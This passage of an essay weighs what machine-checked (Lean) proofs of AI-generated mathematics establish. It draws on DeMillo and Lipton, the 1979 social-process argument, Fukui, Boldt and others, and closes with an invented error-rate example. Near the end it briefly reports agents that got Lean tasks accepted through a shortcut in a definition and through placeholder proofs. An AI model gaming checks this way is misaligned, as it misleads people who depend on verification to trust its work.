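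Approximations are harder to formalize, but it is possible. An author can state the range in which a formula should hold and a limit on its error, and then prove what follows. In the electron example, a hypothesis that v is at most a tenth of c would have ruled out the energy 2mc². The relativistic formula exceeds ½mv² by less than 1% in that range, and Lean could check this bound too. Experiments must still test whether relativity describes real electrons.

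Claims that rest mainly on observation gain much less from formal proof. In a drug trial, Lean could check the theorem behind a statistical test, but not whether the doctors assigned patients at random or recorded the outcomes correctly. Krippendorf and colleagues give history as an example of a field where formalization could do harm. Historical events have many causes that are hard to model, so a checked proof would give a conclusion more authority than the evidence supports.

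## Does a checked proof that nobody has read give knowledge?

Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis although nobody fully understood it at the time. Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that even Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Whether mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true depends on what they need a proof for.

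DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". The two computer scientists are responding to OpenAI's October release, but their argument applies to any Lean proof that nobody has read. It has four premises:

- mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and use;
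- people have to judge whether a formal statement has the right meaning;
- the checker is also software, so somebody has to check it;
- a proof that nobody can read is of little use, even if it is correct.

### The argument of 1979

All four premises have roots in a 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, in which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that formal proofs could make anyone more confident in software. They described a mathematical proof as a message that a mathematician explains to colleagues, circulates as a draft and submits to a journal. Readers who find it convincing restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs, and confidence in it grows with each step.

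De Millo and colleagues knew that mathematicians' checking of each other's proofs was fallible. Eleven years passed before anyone found the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem. An American and a Japanese group of topologists obtained contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a flaw in the other's proof until a third group's work supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues concluded that mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. They argued that a long formal verification of a program would never be checked this way, because nobody would want to read it, and that people could believe it only "as a pure act of faith". They also predicted that no verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size.

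That prediction had failed by 2009, when Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to verified compilers, hardware components and parts of operating systems. The 1979 paper had overestimated the problem of proof length because it assumed that proofs would be written out from first principles. A proof assistant checks each lemma once and then lets other proofs cite it. Asperti and colleagues also recall W. D. Maurer's 1979 reply that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. Leslie Lamport, another early critic, did not believe that a theorem's correctness should be "decided by a general election". According to notes on Lamport's *Letter to the Editor*, the 1979 paper made some excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions about verification.

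DeMillo and Lipton's new argument is that a company can now produce hundreds of long proofs overnight, but mathematicians have no more time to read them than before.

### Belief without reading

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics with AI and Lean, agrees with the 1979 paper that acceptance is a social process but thinks it was wrong about where that process would end up. The people who reviewed the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance and those who rebuilt the code after its release all took part in that process, and none of them had to read the proof.

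Reading also gives less assurance than the first premise suggests. Fukui cites the mathematician Nathanson, who thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication, and concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. A refereed journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture in 2021, but most mathematicians still don't accept it, because two experts had reported a gap they considered irreparable.

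Lean can even make the social process easier. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says mathematicians love being able to work together, "even with people that they never met before". They can use a stranger's lemma without first deciding whether the stranger is reliable.

The premise therefore describes how mathematicians reach agreement, but it doesn't imply that an unread proof can't convince them. DeMillo and Lipton's argument about attention is stronger, because a mathematician can't use Lean to decide which of 722 manuscripts is worth a month's study.

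### The statement still needs a reader

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the second premise with Euler's formula. In a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is supposed to be 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle which solids the formula covers. A proof assistant would have accepted or rejected whatever definition they gave it, but it would not have shown them that they had overlooked solids with holes.

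Hardly anyone disputes this premise. According to Asperti and colleagues, Maurer replied in 1979 that a proof of correctness has a formal and an informal step, and that neither is valid without the other. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, explain why software can't take over the informal step completely. To compare a formal statement with a question in ordinary language, a program would first need a formal version of the question. Somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful, which is the original problem.

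But making this judgement takes much less reading than going through the proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean code for OpenAI's ten August results, including the Connes disproof. The proofs take up 20.6 MB, while the files with the formal statements take up 55.6 KB, about 0.26% of the total. The statement for the Connes disproof is 223 lines long.

However, those few lines are hard to judge. The statement files introduce 218 definitions, 22 of them for the Connes result, so a reader has to know both Lean and von Neumann algebras well. According to OpenAI's records, agents did the review. Four weeks after the release, a mathematician at OpenAI had publicly rebutted Nielsen's objection, and commentators had found an apparent error in it. But Kallel and El Louadi found no public record of an independent specialist who had read the 223 lines and explained what they mean. They add that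 readers who used to work through a proof line by line would notice an odd definition. The statement no longer gets this incidental check when Lean checks the proof instead.

DeMillo and Lipton's argument shows that a program can't fully check definitions on its own, but programs can still help. Sanity lemmas and independent restatements can expose wrong definitions, even if a person has to interpret the results. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that the definitions behind interesting theorems will never be confirmed correct and that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". Lean has accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had reviewed both statements in advance.

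### Doubts about the checker

For the third premise, DeMillo and Lipton rely on Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program is not enough to trust it, because you also have to trust the tools that compile and run it. They list everything a reader of a Lean-verified paper has to trust, starting with the AI model's reasoning. But the model's reasoning doesn't belong on the list, because the kernel checks the finished proof the same way wherever it came from.

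They also cite the false Collatz disproof and attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean, although the bugs in the two programs were unrelated. They worry more about a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma in a shared library could make every statement provable, but running several different checkers makes this unlikely. Errors are also easier to repair than in the written literature. After fixing a bug in a checker, developers can recheck all of Mathlib in minutes, whereas nobody can reread every paper that might depend on a faulty theorem from 1990.

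### What an unread proof is good for

DeMillo and Lipton next suppose that the statement is right and the checker works, and ask, "So what?" In their view, a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not. Mathematicians value proofs for techniques they can adapt to other problems, and a student can't learn a technique from an unreadable file.

Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) distinguishes two benefits of a proof: turning a conjecture into a theorem and helping people understand why the theorem is true. Asperti and colleagues quote the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's suggestion that the two may separate, with computers certifying theorems while mathematicians look for explanations. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) describes that separation as the whole purpose of a formal system like Lean.

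Learning only that a statement is true can be valuable. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". DeMillo and Lipton answer that these theorems are just as valid with the condition, and that nobody would go through the literature deleting it if the hypothesis were proved. But a computer scientist whose algorithm works only if the hypothesis holds could then rely on the algorithm.

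People can also study and rewrite a Lean proof. Fukui reports that five days after the release of the Riemann proof, a new version had cut its 17 million lines to 112,827. Someone also wrote a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but does not prove them. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read. Fukui calls the gap between what mathematicians have verified and what they understand an "understanding debt", and considers closing this gap the main scholarly task that remains.

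An unsuccessful formalization can also be informative. Fukui had submitted a paper of about sixty pages claiming that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the proof was probably wrong but couldn't say where, and advised Fukui to formalize it. Lean accepted the simpler cases, but the general step needed a claim that the paper had skipped. Fukui had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, and had treated this as proof that their values are never square numbers. But t² + 1, for example, is not the square of a polynomial, and its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number. Lean could confirm only that the theorem follows from the missing claim. Fukui therefore learned exactly what was left to prove, and not just that the proof was incomplete.

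How much an explanation matters depends on what someone wants to do with the result. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes Terence Tao's thought experiment about a cancer treatment designed by AI. The treatment has passed a phase 3 trial and has a formal certificate of correctness, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously welcome it. They are right about the patient, but a researcher who wants to adapt the treatment to another cancer would need to know why it works.

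### An appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" and says that a person must study a result and become personally convinced of it to know it.

Friedman takes this standard from René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could doubt. Mathematicians can meet it more often than other people because their objects are abstract. For example, trying and failing to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points convinces you that two is the maximum. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean mechanizes the sceptic's part. Friedman still finds a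 Lean certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic, because mathematicians also use sceptical questioning to sharpen their intuitions.

By this standard, though, mathematicians know very little of what they use. No referee read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and most people who cite Wiles's theorem have not studied its proof. If they still know these theorems are true, they know it from other people's testimony, and they can know a theorem that Lean has verified in the same way.

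The testimony behind a Lean proof is also easier to test. After the Riemann proof came out, the astrophysicist Angela Collier joked online about an AI proof 250,000 pages long that neither its author nor anyone else could check. As sunshowers objects, people can check it, and a person who runs a checker doesn't have to trust Alpöge. Most people haven't run one, so Friedman is right that they rely on authority. But they rely on reports of a procedure that others can repeat, which is better than relying on an expert's opinion of a long argument. They can know that the theorem is true, but they don't know why, and running a checker wouldn't show them.

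Reputation can still affect how many people check a proof. Fukui points out that the kernel would have returned the same result if an unknown author had released the Riemann files, but dozens of people might not have spent their evening running it.

### What authors should supply

The Leiden Declaration, a widely endorsed statement by mathematicians from June 2026, asks authors to disclose their use of language models, search for earlier work that the models didn't cite, and provide formalizations where feasible and appropriate. In August, Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, proposed stricter rules. Anyone who reports a result obtained with a language model should supply three things:

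- a formalization, because such models often make subtle mistakes;
- an explanation written by a person who understands the whole argument;
- the prompts, the exact version of the model and any harness, so that others can learn how the model found the result.

The explanation is necessary partly because language models tend to explain routine steps in detail and new ones only briefly, as referees noticed in a test called First Proof. Boldt does not ask that the Lean code meet Mathlib's standards, because that takes specialized knowledge. Boldt considers it fair to apply these rules only to mathematicians who use AI, because they do much less of the work and because referees need protection from a flood of quickly generated papers.

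Anthropic similarly does not think a formalized proof should replace an exposition people can understand, but it adds that formalization may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI-generated results. The Riemann release by one of its mathematicians provided the formalization Boldt demanded but not the explanation. According to Fukui, Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document.

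DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance wouldn't certify the proof, but a company that repeatedly presented bad proofs would damage its reputation. The talk would show whether anyone understands the proof, but for a proof as long as the first Lean version of the Riemann proof, it would be much weaker evidence of correctness than a run of the checker.

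Kallel and El Louadi want companies to publish their failures as well, by reporting how many problems they attempted, how many they abandoned and how they chose the problems. They also want companies to say who reviewed each formal statement and which definitions are new. OpenAI's August announcement gave a cost per problem but not the number of attempts, which matters to anyone drawing conclusions about a model's other work.

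### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI system claims 100 theorems, of which 90 are true and 10 are false. Agents then try to prove all of them in Lean. They succeed with 90% of the true ones. They also get Lean to accept a proof for 5% of the false ones, because the formal statement is wrong and happens to be provable. On average, the results are:

| Outcome | True | False | Share that is false |
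|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof | 81 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| The agents try and fail | 9 | 9.5 | 51% |
| All claims | 90 | 10 | 10% |

If Lean accepts a proof of a claim, the chance that the claim is false falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the agents fail to find a proof, that chance rises to about 51%. The agents fail on only one true theorem in ten, but 90% of the claims are true, so these failures are about as numerous as the false claims.

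The result depends heavily on the 5% rate at which false theorems get through. If half of them got through, 5 of the 86 accepted claims, or about 6%, would be false. If a careful reader of the statements cut the rate to 1%, about 0.1% of accepted claims would be false. So spending a few hours reading the formal statement can reduce the risk of error more than running the checker again.

Misleading acceptances can be common when nobody looks for them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a group of agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition, and a study in which auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on a placeholder. These figures are shares of tasks or compiled proofs, so they are not directly comparable with the 5%, which is a share of false theorems. An axiom check would also have caught the placeholders. Still, the figures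 are a reason not to assume that the rate is low in unaudited code.

Readers also need to know whether anyone tried to formalize a claim. If the agents in the example had picked 50 of the 100 claims at random and never tried the rest, each untried claim would still have a 10% chance of being false. A reader who saw only that a paper had no Lean code couldn't tell whether the agents had failed or had never tried. Among all the claims without Lean code, about 16% would be false. Readers face the same uncertainty about the many OpenAI papers from October that have no Lean code, and the real error rate in those papers could be much higher or lower than in the example.

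### From checked theorems to unchecked arguments

Dozens of theorems accepted by Lean are some evidence of a model's ability, and so some reason to trust the same model's arguments that nobody has formalized. But if a company publishes only its successes, readers can learn very little from them about how often the model is wrong.

A careless system that is wrong about half of its claims can produce more verified theorems than the system in the example, which is wrong about 10% of its claims. If the careless system makes 200 claims and the acceptance rates are the same, Lean accepts 90 of its 100 true theorems and 5 of its 100 false ones. The company that runs it can publish 95 verified theorems, compared with 81 or 82 from the better system, and about 95% of them are true. A reader who sees only this list would have no reason to suspect that an unchecked claim from the careless system is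 as likely to be false as true, because Lean rejected most of the false claims and the company did not publish the rejected ones.

OpenAI reportedly gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, so outsiders can estimate how often it produced a paper, but they can't calculate how often a finished paper was wrong. To measure that error rate, someone would have to choose finished papers at random before anyone had tried to formalize them, examine each one, and publish every result.

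The second round of First Proof, which Boldt describes, comes closer to such a test. Its organizers chose ten research problems in advance and gave them to four AI systems, which worked without human help. Several experts judged each solution without knowing where it came from. Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution. This result combines all four systems, so it is not the success rate of any one of them, but it does include the failures.

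Lean's acceptance of a proof is also a poor measure of a model's written reasoning, because an agent can repair a faulty argument while formalizing it. Somebody has to check the written argument too. OSVerify's developers did this for eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them.

Lean may also have helped produce the verified theorems. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes new results while it is still working on them, and appears to use the partial proofs to test its hypotheses. A model that works this way can drop a false idea as soon as the Lean proof fails, whereas in a field with no such checker it could carry the idea through to its conclusion.
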